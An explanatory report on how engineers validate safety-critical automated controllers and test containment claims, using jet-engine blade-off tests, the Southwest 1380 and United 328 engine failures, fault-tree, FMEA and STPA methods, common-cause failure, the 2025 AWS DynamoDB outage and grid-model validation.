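# Validating safety-critical automated controllers and judging claims that a failure was, or would have been, contained

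## Automated controllers, rare faults and contained failures

An automated controller is a device or program that measures a physical or computer system and acts on it without waiting for a person. Controllers disconnect damaged power lines, reroute traffic in data networks, trim aircraft and brake cars. Engineers call a controller safety-critical when people could get hurt, or lose a service they depend on, if it did the wrong thing or failed to act.

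Makers and operators of such controllers often state that if some part failed, the damage would stay within set limits. A containment claim is a statement that a named failure stayed, will stay or would have stayed inside a stated boundary. These claims are hard to check because the failures are rare and nobody wants to cause one. Engineers rely instead on models, staged tests and records of past failures.

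### Measurement, decision, action

A protective relay is one of the simplest controllers. It protects one piece of a power grid, such as a high-voltage line, against short circuits, and it works in a loop. Instrument transformers scale the line's voltage and current down to levels the relay can measure. One common type of relay divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance in ohms and compares it with a setting. If the impedance drops below the setting, the relay signals a circuit breaker, which opens and disconnects the line.

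As a made-up example, suppose the line has an impedance of 40 ohms from end to end and the relay is set to 32 ohms. In ordinary service the relay measures 133,000 volts and 500 amperes, which gives 266 ohms, and the breaker stays closed. A short circuit halfway along leaves only 20 ohms of line between the relay and the fault. The current surges and the voltage sags, so the measured impedance falls below the setting and the relay trips the breaker. The whole sequence usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Engineers keep the setting below the full 40 ohms because a small measurement error could otherwise make the relay trip for a short circuit on the next line, which a different relay ought to clear.

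A load-shedding scheme does a similar job for a whole region. Generation and consumption on a grid have to match from moment to moment. When a large power station drops out, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) falls with them. If it falls far enough, other power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, and the shortfall grows. To prevent this, load-shedding controllers disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies until consumption matches what the remaining generators can supply.

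Take an invented grid controller that does this for one region. A station supplying 1,000 megawatts has just dropped out, and the generators still running have a combined rating of 10,000 megawatts. The frequency at first falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall, S the combined rating of the running generators, and H their inertia constant, meaning the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that full rating. With f₀ at 60 hertz and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second. If the invented controller starts to disconnect customers at 59.3 hertz, it has to act after about 0.9 seconds, leaving aside any help from generators that raise their output in the meantime. No operator could diagnose the problem and respond in that time, which is why the job goes to a machine.

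The same events are rare. A relay may protect a line for years between short circuits, and a load-shedding scheme may operate only a few times, or never, during its service life. Records of real operations are therefore few, and each reflects the conditions at the time. A scheme's performance on a hot afternoon with heavy imports is limited evidence of how it would perform on a windy night. Utilities do sometimes stage a short circuit on a real line, but they are very unlikely to trip a tenth of a region's generation to test which customers lose power.

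### Faults, failures and barriers

A fault is a defect or disturbance, such as a short circuit or a software error, that may cause a failure. A failure is the loss of a function that a component or system was meant to perform. A failure can occur years after the fault that causes it. For example, a wrong relay setting is a fault from the day a technician enters it, but it may do no harm until the line short-circuits and the breaker fails to open.

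A barrier is anything people rely on to stop a failure from spreading, such as a relay, a software limit or an operator. A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act. (Grid engineers also use "demand" to mean electricity consumption, but this report does not.) A barrier has no track record until it has faced a demand, however long it has been in place.

Containment means keeping the effects of a failure inside a stated boundary. Prevention stops the failure from happening, as when a utility trims the trees beside a power line. Detection is finding out that something has gone wrong, which the invented grid controller does by measuring frequency. Recovery is restoring the lost function, which on a grid means reconnecting customers once there is enough generation for them. Between detection and recovery, the invented controller tries to contain the failure by deliberately cutting off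 some customers so that the rest keep their supply. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the customers it cut off were already inside the boundary.

Since nobody can test such a controller on a collapsing grid, much of the evidence for it comes from simulation, which involves two more terms. Model verification is checking that a model's structure and settings match the design and settings of the real equipment. Model validation is comparing the model's results with measurements of the real system. (The power industry has official wordings for both.) Validating the controller itself is a separate task, which requires evidence that the controller does what it should when a demand arrives. An excellent model might show that the invented controller disconnects too few customers, and a controller might be sound even though nobody has ever compared its model with a recording.

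### The blade-off test

The term "contained failure" has its most settled meaning in jet engines. The US regulator has defined it and requires a test for it, and investigators have since compared the test with real failures. The barrier is also simple, because an engine's case only has to be strong enough and doesn't have to measure or decide anything.

The failure considered here is the loss of an engine blade. Each fan blade of the CFM56-7B, an engine on the Boeing 737, weighs nearly 11 pounds, and one that breaks off at full speed strikes the surrounding case with great force. *Turbine Engine Rotor Blade Containment/Durability* (1990), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines "contained" to mean that "no fragments are released through the engine structure". That structure surrounds the main rotors and runs from the forward-most flange of the case to the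 rear-most. It is roughly a tube open at both ends, so a failure can count as contained even if fragments fly out of the air inlet at the front or the exhaust at the back.

The test comes from section 33.94, *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests*, in title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (a) calls for one test with a compressor or fan blade and another with a turbine blade, though analysis may replace one of them under certain conditions. Under the rule and the FAA's circular, which adds details, a test runs as follows.

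1. The manufacturer works out which blade is most critical, meaning the one that leaves the case the least margin against penetration and throws the rotor most out of balance. The heaviest blade is not always the worst, since a lighter one without a shroud at its tip can concentrate its force on a smaller area.
2. Engineers fit the engine with a typical aircraft inlet and exhaust, or with equivalents that load the case in the same way.
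3. They run the engine at its maximum permissible speed and release the blade at the outermost groove that holds it to the disc, so that practically the whole blade comes away. If disc and blades are a single piece, at least 80 percent of the blade must go. Aviation Week's *How Regulators, OEMs Are Addressing Aircraft Nacelle Safety* describes technicians rigging the blade with explosives and filming the result on an open-air stand.
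4. Nobody adjusts the engine's controls for at least 15 seconds after the first sign that a pilot would notice. The FAA chose the pause to allow for the time a crew needs to recognise the problem and react. The engine must then shut down successfully, unless the damage has already stopped it.
5. The engine passes if the case has contained the damage, nothing has caught fire and the mountings that hold the engine to the aircraft are intact.

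An engine will normally fail the containment test if a fragment gets out through the side of the case, even if the fragment has hardly any speed left. A fragment that leaves through the front does not make the engine fail, but the manufacturer records its energy and path in the installation manual, and the airframe's designers have to account for it in their design.

In the same circular, the FAA acknowledged that after a blade separates, random secondary events may follow whose course nobody can precisely predict. A single successful test therefore shows only one of the possible outcomes.

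In its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on Southwest Airlines flight 3472, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later reconstructed how CFM International had tested the CFM56-7B engine. CFM ran eight development tests on rigs and two certification tests on engines. In a rig test in August 1995, the blade broke into five pieces, one of which spiralled forward and went through the inner and outer walls of the inlet. The test also left a small hole in the fan case. CFM redesigned the case, and Boeing had a shield added to the inlet.

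In the first certification test, in April 1996, the new case withstood the initial impact and no blade fragment pierced the shield. Five more blades then slid forward out of the disc, and debris went through the case and the inlet. The joint between the inlet's rear bulkhead and the ring that attaches it to the engine separated all the way round. Boeing and the inlet's manufacturer decided against a redesign, largely because the inlet had stayed attached. CFM changed the part that holds the blades in place and passed a second test that December, with a bellmouth (a plain intake duct) instead of the inlet.

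The first test also left out the fan cowl, the pair of hinged doors that cover the fan case. This was standard industry practice because the cowl would have hidden the case from view. CFM gave the results to Boeing, whose engineers calculated that a lost blade should not cause the inlet or its components to separate and endanger the aircraft.

### Southwest 1380

On April 17, 2018, a fan blade broke at the root in the left engine of Southwest Airlines flight 1380, a Boeing 737 climbing through about 32,000 feet. The fragments did not come out through the side of the engine, according to Aviation Week, but parts of the inlet and fan cowl broke away. A piece of a cowl latch hit the fuselage beside a window at row 14, the window came out, and the cabin lost pressure. One passenger died and eight had minor injuries.

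The NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019) traces the damage to where the blade struck the engine case. In the certification tests, CFM had released the blade at the twelve o'clock position. On flight 1380 the blade hit the case at six o'clock, close to a fitting that connects the case to the bottom of the cowl and helps the cowl keep its shape. The case stopped the blade, but the impact sent a load through the fitting that Boeing had not allowed for in designing the cowl. Cracks spread from the fitting and severed the three latches that joined the cowl's two halves.

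There had been a warning twenty months earlier, in August 2016, when a blade broke in the same type of engine on Flight 3472 near Pensacola, Florida. The NTSB found no hole through the fan case, but most of the inlet tore off, and a large piece of it cut a 16-by-5-inch gash in the fuselage. The cabin lost pressure, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB concluded that, given the results of CFM's tests and Boeing's analyses, nobody could have predicted what followed the blade's release in either accident. That is easy to accept for the cowl, because no test had included one, but it seems less justified for the inlet. The rivets between the inlet's rear bulkhead and the attach ring sheared all the way round on flight 3472, and the same joint had parted in a test in April 1996. Boeing had some grounds for discounting the earlier damage, because five extra blades had slid out of the disc in that test.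 The fragments on flight 3472 were also heavier in total and flew at a wider angle than those in any of the certification tests.

Most of the NTSB (2019) recommendations after flight 1380 concern the parts around the engine. The board asked the FAA to require Boeing to find the critical impact locations on the fan case, redesign the cowl accordingly, and fit the new cowl to both new and existing aircraft in the affected 737 family. It also asked the FAA and its European counterpart to have engine and aircraft manufacturers jointly analyse every critical impact location under all engine operating conditions, and use the findings to design the nacelle, the housing that includes the inlet and cowl. The remaining recommendations deal with seating and crew procedures.

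Boeing publicly emphasized prevention. FOX 4's *Safety board favors redesign of engine part on Boeing 737s* quotes Boeing spokesman Peter Pedraza as saying that the issue was "completely mitigated by the fan blade inspections", although Boeing was also working on a design change. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, wanted more containment than the board had asked for. In FlightGlobal's *Boeing commits to NTSB's recommended CFM56 fan cowl*, he argued that a stronger cowl only partly addresses the problem and suggested extending the containment ring to catch pieces that fly forward.

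### United 328

An engine failure on February 20, 2021, bears on both arguments, although it involved a different aircraft and engine. United Airlines flight 328, a Boeing 777 with Pratt & Whitney PW4077 engines, was five minutes out of Denver when a fan blade in the right engine broke off across its full width. It was the fourth such fatigue failure recorded on 777s with this family of engines.

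The case held, but the margin looks thin. The case is an aluminium cylinder inside a belt of many layers of Kevlar. A piece of blade went through the inner layers, and investigators found it still lodged in the belt. The third layer from the outside had a hole, the outer two had torn, and the belt bulged outward about three inches. The NTSB judged in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the flight, from September 2023, that the case "successfully contained the fan blade fragments".

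The skin of the inlet's front lip, the beam supporting the fan cowls, and parts of the inlet, cowls and thrust reversers came off and fell over about 40 acres of Broomfield, Colorado, including a public park. One piece hit a vehicle and another hit a house. No one was injured on the ground or among the 239 people on board. Certification standards do not allow the inlet and cowls to separate after the loss of a blade.

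The test hardware is part of the explanation. The inlet in the certification tests had an aluminium structure, while the inlet on the wing had bulkhead panels of carbon-fibre composite. Aluminium can bend and absorb energy, and according to the NTSB the composite could not spread the load in the same way. Boeing's simulations support this only in part. They gave a bulkhead displacement of 0.47 inch for the aluminium version, which survived, and 0.55 inch for the composite one in a similar failure in 2018, which did not. In a milder failure in 2010, the composite buckled at 0.46 inch without failing. The composite therefore broke under a larger displacement than the aluminium faced, so the figures alone do not separate the effect of the material from the effect of the blow. Even so, verification is supposed to catch such differences between a test article and the equipment in service.

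The engine also caught fire, which on the test stand would have been enough to fail it. The crew had a warning within seconds, followed the checklist and discharged both extinguisher bottles, but the engine burned until after landing. A valve that should have cut off the supply of hydraulic fluid stayed open because lubricant had contaminated its motor. The fire burned through the lower part of the thrust reverser in roughly six to nine minutes, although the standard required the materials to last fifteen.

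Inspection had not prevented the fracture either. Thermal images from 2016 showed two faint indications close to where the crack began, which an inspector attributed to camera noise or loose grit. The procedure called for a second inspection or a team review, and the NTSB found no record of either. Reviewers re-examined the data after the 2018 failure and passed the blade again. This history makes it hard to treat inspection as a reason to worry less about the cowl, at least for this engine.

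Regulators and manufacturers had already acted by the time of the final report, which mostly records what they did. The FAA grounded the affected 777s until operators had inspected the blades. It later ordered repeated inspections, changes to keep the inlet attached, shields against debris, and regular checks of the valve.

### Where the boundary runs

Official categories are little help in deciding whether these failures were contained. The NTSB classed flights 3472 and 1380 as accidents with substantial damage to the aircraft, and flight 328 as an incident with minor damage, though the fan case had stopped the blade in all three. Sources also use the word "uncontained" inconsistently. One copy of the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report* on flight 3472 has the heading "Uncontained engine failure", while the copy in the board's own database lists a powerplant malfunction. The Flight Safety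 Foundation calls flight 1380 an uncontained failure, and FlightGlobal says the same of flight 328. The consultancy Aerossurance objects in *‘Uncontained’ CFM56-7 FBO Failures* that "uncontained" properly means the blades left through the side, whereas on both Southwest flights they left forwards.

Much of this disagreement goes away once each writer says which boundary is meant.

| Boundary | Southwest 3472 (2016) | Southwest 1380 (2018) | United 328 (2021) |
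| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fragment leaves through the fan case | Held | Held | Held, with a piece of blade lodged in the belt |
| Inlet and cowls stay on the aircraft | Most of the inlet lost | Parts of inlet and cowl lost | Parts of inlet, cowls and thrust reversers lost |
| People on board stay unhurt | Held, though the cabin lost pressure | One death, eight minor injuries | Held |

A manufacturer can truthfully say that all three engines contained their blades, but a passenger who hears the word is probably thinking of the bottom row. The FAA's definition is clear and serves engine designers well, but it doesn't extend past the flange where the inlet begins, so the meaning of "contained" is unclear unless the definition is given with it.

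The invented grid controller raises the same difficulty. Suppose it disconnects 1,000 megawatts of customers and the frequency recovers. The controller's operator might report that the failure was contained, meaning that the region did not black out. A neighbouring utility would want to know whether the sudden change in power flows overloaded the lines between the two regions, and a hospital in one of the disconnected blocks would judge the event differently from both. All three could be using the same correct recording of the event.

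## Stating the claim and finding what could defeat it

"The controller will contain the loss of a power station" is too loose to test, because whoever says it can choose the boundary after the event. The jet-engine cases showed how much depends on that choice. A testable claim specifies the fault, the boundary, the time limit, the operating conditions, the probability and the version of the controller. Such a claim for the invented grid controller might read as follows.

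> After a sudden loss of 1,200 megawatts of generation, version 3.2 of the controller disconnects selected customers within 0.5 seconds. If at least 10,000 megawatts of generators are still running, nobody outside the region loses supply in at least 999 of 1,000 such events.

The operator expects one such loss every five years. The backup is a set of fixed-setting relays that disconnect other blocks of customers if the frequency falls too far.

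### The parts of the claim

The half-second limit comes from how fast the frequency falls. Suppose the region shares a small grid with its neighbours, and the generators still running on it have an inertia constant of 4 seconds. By the same formula as before, the frequency at first drops by 0.9 hertz per second. This version of the controller acts on a signal from the power station's own circuit breakers, without waiting for the frequency to fall. If it acts at the half-second limit, the frequency is still about 59.55 hertz. The backup relays start at 59.3 hertz, which the grid would reach after roughly 0.8 seconds. At 59.0 hertz, after 1.1 seconds, the neighbouring utilities' relays begin to disconnect those utilities' customers, and the failure has crossed the boundary.

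Those times hold only under certain operating conditions. Wind and solar plants usually add little inertia, so 10,000 megawatts of generation on a windy night might have an inertia constant of only 2 seconds. The frequency would then fall twice as fast and reach 59.0 hertz after 0.56 seconds. A controller that only just met its limit would have almost no spare time, and the relays would have less than a fifth of a second to back it up. The claim as worded covers that night too, so it needs to specify a minimum inertia as well as a minimum number of megawatts.

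Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, warn about gaps of this kind. They want developers to write down an operational domain model, which sets out the conditions within which the system can be shown to be acceptably safe. In one example, an office robot's model lists "walls" without giving their material. A laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall, so the robot could meet a hazard that its makers never assessed. They also point out that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

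The boundary in the invented claim is the edge of the region, so the claim allows any number of customers inside it to lose supply. A separate claim would have to cover whether the controller disconnects the right customers and spares the hospitals. The time limit covers the controller's action but not how long the neighbouring regions have to stay supplied. If a line between the regions overloads and a neighbour blacks out ten minutes later, the two utilities will probably disagree about whether the failure was contained. They would do better to agree beforehand on a period, such as thirty minutes.

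The probability is per loss of a power station, and people easily confuse it with a rate over time. If one loss in 1,000 leads to an escape and the grid loses a station every five years, a failure escapes once in 5,000 years on average. On a grid that lost a station twice a year, the same controller would let a failure out about once in 500 years. The difference comes from the power stations, so a vendor who advertises the 5,000-year figure is taking credit for somebody else's equipment.

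The claim should include the controller's version because engineers test a particular design. Earlier results may still hold after a software update or a change of settings, but somebody has to show that they do. The Boeing 777's untested composite inlet is an example of what can happen when nobody does.

### Was, will be, would have been

"It was contained" is a claim about an observed event. For example, a power station dropped out and nobody outside the region lost supply. Recordings and outage logs can settle this if they cover the whole boundary. They don't alone show that the controller contained the failure, because the remaining generators may have raised their output fast enough without it.

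"It will be contained" is a prediction, and so is the claim of 999 in 1,000. A single success fits that claim, but it would fit a claim of 9 in 10 almost as well, and a single escape would not strictly disprove the 999 in 1,000 claim. The operator can expect only about six such losses in thirty years of service, too few to show whether the claim is true.

"It would have been contained" is a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. After a blackout elsewhere, a vendor might say that its controller would have kept the damage inside one region. The controller was not there, so no recording can show this. The vendor has to reconstruct the blackout in a model and then add the controller, changing nothing else. Whether anyone should believe the result depends on how the vendor did both.

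Everyday wording often blurs these differences. "The system is designed to contain the loss of any one station" describes an intention, but a listener could easily take it to mean that the system has contained such losses before.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. Engineers often write one as a clause beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a small drone has enough charge to complete its flight, unless its battery monitor is uncalibrated. The paper sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, changes in operating conditions and weak evidence.

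One of the fallacies is arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. People could easily make the same mistake about a load-shedding controller that has never failed because it has never had to shed load. The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and the illustrations mostly concern small drones, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how claims usually go wrong.

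However, a checklist doesn't lead an analyst through a particular design. Engineers have more systematic methods for that, and each tends to miss different things.

### Fault trees and failure modes

In a fault tree, analysts start with the unwanted outcome and work backwards. For the invented controller, the outcome is "customers outside the region lose supply after a loss of 1,200 megawatts". The analysts draw an AND gate directly beneath it, with one branch for the controller and another for the relays, because both have to fail. They draw an OR gate beneath the controller's failure, because any one of several events is enough to cause it. The signal from the power station might not arrive, the software might have stopped, the breakers might stick, or the selected customers might be using too little power at that hour.

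The analysts then list the smallest combinations of events that produce the outcome. Most combinations take one event from each branch. If a single event is enough, the backup gives no protection against that event. The failure of a substation battery could be such an event if the battery powered both the controller's equipment and the relays. The list will show this only if the analysts enter the battery failure as the same event in both branches. If they enter "controller loses power" in one and "relays lose power" in the other, the calculation treats the two as independent.

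Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. Analysts go through the components, list the ways each can fail and work out the effect of each failure. A few rows for the invented controller might look like this.

| Component | How it fails | Effect if nothing else fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link from the power station | Signal arrives late | Controller misses its limit and the relays act |
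| Circuit breaker | Stays closed | One block of customers stays connected |
| Backup relays | Frequency setting too low | None until the controller fails |

The row for the relays is valuable because that fault could stay hidden for years. The table also shows a weakness of the method: each row ends more or less harmlessly, but a late signal combined with a wrong relay setting would let the failure escape containment. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using FMEA once engineers know the actual components, perhaps with a fault tree to trace how one event leads to another.

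Neither FMEA nor fault tree analysis deals well with accidents in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements, so the software shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software had both behaved as their designers intended. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, classes such cases as "unsafe but not unreliable" and assigns them to STPA instead.

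### The control-loop method

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts define the losses they want to avoid, draw the controllers with their commands and feedback, identify the commands that could be unsafe, and look for scenarios in which those commands could lead to a loss. For the third step, Leveson and Thomas give four ways a control action can be unsafe. Here is how each applies to the invented controller.

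1. The controller fails to disconnect customers after a large loss.
2. It disconnects customers when there has been no loss, or disconnects too many or too few.
3. It disconnects them too late, or reconnects them before there is enough generation.
4. It stops an action too soon or continues it for too long. This applies only to continuous actions, such as holding a brake on, and the invented controller sends separate commands to disconnect and reconnect.

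The description of an unsafe action must also include its context, since engineers would never have included a command that was always dangerous. One entry might be "the controller disconnects a group of streets while their rooftop solar panels are supplying the grid". The analysts then look for a cause, and an outdated list of streets is enough. If an engineer drew up the list in winter, some of those streets may be producing more power than they use when it is noon in July, and disconnecting them makes the shortfall worse. Because the link, the breakers and the software all work, an FMEA would probably miss this, and a fault tree would include it only if somebody had already thought of it.

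The analysts also keep an unsafe action on the list even if a backup exists. Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, and in the worst case the backup does not work. This is useful when looking for shared causes, but it means the analysis includes no probabilities. The analysts might find twenty ways for a failure to leave the region without learning whether together they amount to 1 loss in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

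Leveson and Thomas report that, in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops for details, so this is weak evidence of how well it would work when other people use it. They also call the four types of unsafe action provably complete, which may be right but doesn't make the list of causes complete. Thomas's goals for a more formal version of the last step include helping new practitioners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps.

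A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the main claim of a safety case as unsupported until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. No team could ever finish if this rule were taken literally, because nobody can dismiss a defeater that nobody has thought of. But the rule does make it harder for a team to quietly drop an awkward defeater that is already on its list.

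In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater. It lists the system version, the conditions in which the defeater applies, the affected component, the remaining risk and what should prompt a reassessment. They derived the format from 46 papers and have tried it in two case studies, so it is unclear how well it would work in ordinary use. Even so, recording a version number and conditions would have been useful for the winter list of streets.

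### When the backup fails with the controller

At the AND gate in the fault tree, analysts multiply. Suppose the invented controller fails in 1 loss out of 100, and the relays fail on 1 out of 10 of the occasions when they have to step in. If the two fail independently, the probability that a failure gets out is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 1 escape in 1,000 losses, and the claim holds with nothing to spare.

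Now suppose that 10 percent of the controller's failures also disable the relays, because both depend on the same substation battery. In the remaining 90 percent, the relays fail at their usual rate of 1 in 10. The probability becomes

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0019

This is nearly double the limit, so the claim fails even though the controller is as reliable as before. The only change is that the relays now fail in 19 percent of the cases where they have to act, up from 10 percent.

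The operator might respond by improving the equipment. Some possibilities give these results.

| Share of controller failures that disable the relays | Controller fails | Relays otherwise fail | Failures that get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.0019 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.00109 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.00109 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 0.00095 |

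Relays that are ten times as reliable would not make the claim hold, because the shared failures alone use up the whole allowance (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Even perfect relays would only bring the operator back to the limit. A separate battery would do just as much if it completely removed the shared cause.

The table also shows that the original result had no margin, so an input rounded to "1 in 100" cannot support the claim. If the controller's true failure rate were 1.1 in 100, the claim would fail even without a shared cause. Gohar and colleagues classify this kind of error as pseudo-precision in their taxonomy, and give the example of a drone cleared to fly because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18.

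When one shared cause makes several barriers fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Nuclear engineers have studied these failures for decades because their plants rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. In a report on how its analysts rate safety deficiencies, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that a raised potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk. The NRC's handbook on internal events lists several models for estimating that potential. The beta-factor model assigns a fixed share of a component's failures to causes that disable the whole group, much like the 10 percent here. The alpha-factor model uses counts of past events to estimate how often exactly two, exactly three, or more components fail together.

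These models need data, and they mostly describe groups of identical parts. A software controller and a set of relays are not identical, and few operators have a useful record of the two failing together, so the 10 percent is usually a judgement. Anyone reviewing the claim should ask how the result changes at 1 percent and at 30 percent. At 30 percent, it is 0.0037.

Sometimes the failure itself disables the barrier. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013, when two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. If a battery did malfunction, fans and valves were supposed to clear the smoke. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. An estimate of how often the valves stick would not have accounted for this.

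### Three copies and one empty record

A large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, involved a subtler dependence. It began late on October 19, 2025, in the group of data centres that AWS calls its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the mechanism.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. An automated controller keeps DynamoDB's addresses up to date. Its Planner regularly draws up a plan that assigns traffic to machines, and its Enactor writes the plan into the directory. AWS ran three Enactors, each in a separate zone, and describes them as operating "redundantly and fully independently". They went wrong in the following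 order.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then began to work through its list of addresses but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner continued to produce newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to the whole list.
3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
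5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. Every numerical address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region disappeared.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. It also left every Enactor unable to apply later plans. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 the next morning, Pacific time.

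The redundant Enactors created the route by which the failure escaped, since this particular sequence could not have happened with only one. The two Enactors involved both followed their instructions, and the first was merely slow. A fault tree might place all three Enactors beneath an AND gate, which would make them look like a strong barrier. If each failed 1 time in 100, the calculated chance of all three failing would be one in a million. That figure would have been irrelevant here, because the sequence did not depend on all three failing.

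In an FMEA, a slow Enactor would probably have looked harmless, since two others could do its work. STPA prompts analysts to consider actions that come too late or in the wrong order, and an analyst who applied this to "write plan" and "delete plan" might have found the conflict. But AWS does not report which methods its engineers had used, and a prompt that fits a known accident does not prove that a team would have found the problem in advance.

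The usual advice about redundancy might not have helped either. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share the same limitations and fail in the same way when given the same inputs, and they recommend diversity, for example by having separate teams develop the components. But three Enactors built by different teams could still have collided if each had checked the plan once and then trusted the result. The Enactors were not independent, because they all wrote to the same directory and the clean-up acted on that directory.

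The damage continued long after the addresses came back. The software that manages AWS's physical servers must use DynamoDB to renew a lease on each one. Once the database returned, so many leases needed renewing that they expired before the software could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic check began to remove healthy load balancers, which share out traffic, because the network settings of some new machines had not yet arrived. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic response, which was meant to keep faulty equipment out of service but had reduced working capacity. Customers could not launch new virtual servers normally until 1:50 in the afternoon, more than eleven hours after the original repair.

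AWS reports some specific observations about how well the failure was contained, such as that virtual servers already running when the event began stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. Some effects did reach other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of the Redshift data service in every region could not run queries with one type of credential, because a defect sent a necessary lookup to Northern Virginia. Some customers outside the region also had trouble signing in to the AWS console.

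The customer support site shows why the wording matters. AWS says it "successfully failed over to another region as designed", but customers could not open or view support cases. A subsystem that looks up account details had started to return invalid answers, which locked legitimate users out. Engineers had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if it failed to respond successfully, but not if it returned an invalid answer.

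AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them on again. The next claim that a failure would be contained will therefore be a prediction about a new version.

There could also be a race between the invented grid controller and the backup relays. Suppose a slow link delays the controller's command until 0.7 seconds after the loss, and the breakers take another 0.1 seconds to open. By then the frequency has fallen below 59.3 hertz, and the relays may have started too. If the controller and the relays each disconnect 1,200 megawatts of customers, the region ends up with 1,200 megawatts more generation than it needs, and the surplus flows over the lines to its neighbours and may overload them. The calculation with the shared battery counts this event as a success because the relays acted.

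## Validating the simulation model

A timing difference of a tenth of a second can determine whether the hypothetical controller and its backup relays both disconnect customers. The operator's engineers have to work this out in a simulation, and someone then has to decide whether to trust the result. The usual check is to run a disturbance recorded on the real grid through the model and compare the model's response with the grid's.

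### From the settings to a stated range

A careful version of that check goes as follows.

1. Engineers verify the settings. They read the thresholds, time delays, control modes and software versions from the installed equipment and compare them with those in the model.
2. They choose recorded disturbances that resemble the events the model has to predict, both in size and in operating conditions. They put at least one recording aside for later.
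3. They set an acceptance limit, meaning the largest disagreement they will tolerate, before anyone has seen a result. Afterwards it is too tempting to pick a limit that the model happens to meet.
4. They replay each disturbance. The model starts from the state of the grid just before the event, with the same generators running and the same power flows. The engineers introduce only the cause, such as the loss of a station, and the model has to calculate the rest.
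5. They compare the calculated curves with the recorded ones, including how fast the frequency fell, how low it went, where it settled and which relays operated.
6. If the disagreement exceeds the limit, they look for a physical cause, correct the model and try it on the recording they put aside.
7. They write down the range in which other people may use the model. It covers the sizes of disturbance, the operating conditions and the equipment versions for which they have evidence.

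For a single power plant, step 4 is simpler. Engineers can feed the recorded voltage and frequency into the plant's model and compare the power it produces with what the real plant produced. (Replaying an event with one action changed, to find out what would have happened, raises further problems.)

The recording in step 6 has to be one that wasn't used to tune the model. A grid model has thousands of adjustable parameters, so an engineer with enough time can make it fit almost any single event, sometimes through two errors that offset each other.

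### An error of 0.2 percent

Suppose the operator of the example grid raises the setting of its backup relays from 59.3 to 59.5 hertz, and the grid later loses 1,200 megawatts of generation. The recorded frequency falls to 59.45 hertz, low enough to trigger the relays. When the engineers replay the event in the model, the frequency falls only to 59.55 hertz, and the simulated relays don't act.

The two minimums differ by 0.10 hertz, which is 0.2 percent of the frequency. That sounds excellent. But a grid's frequency never goes anywhere near zero, so almost any error looks small beside it. The model's job is to predict the dip below 60 hertz, which was 0.55 hertz on the real grid and 0.45 in the simulation. The error is therefore

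0.10 / 0.55 = 18 percent

of the dip, and it reverses the answer to the question the operator was asking.

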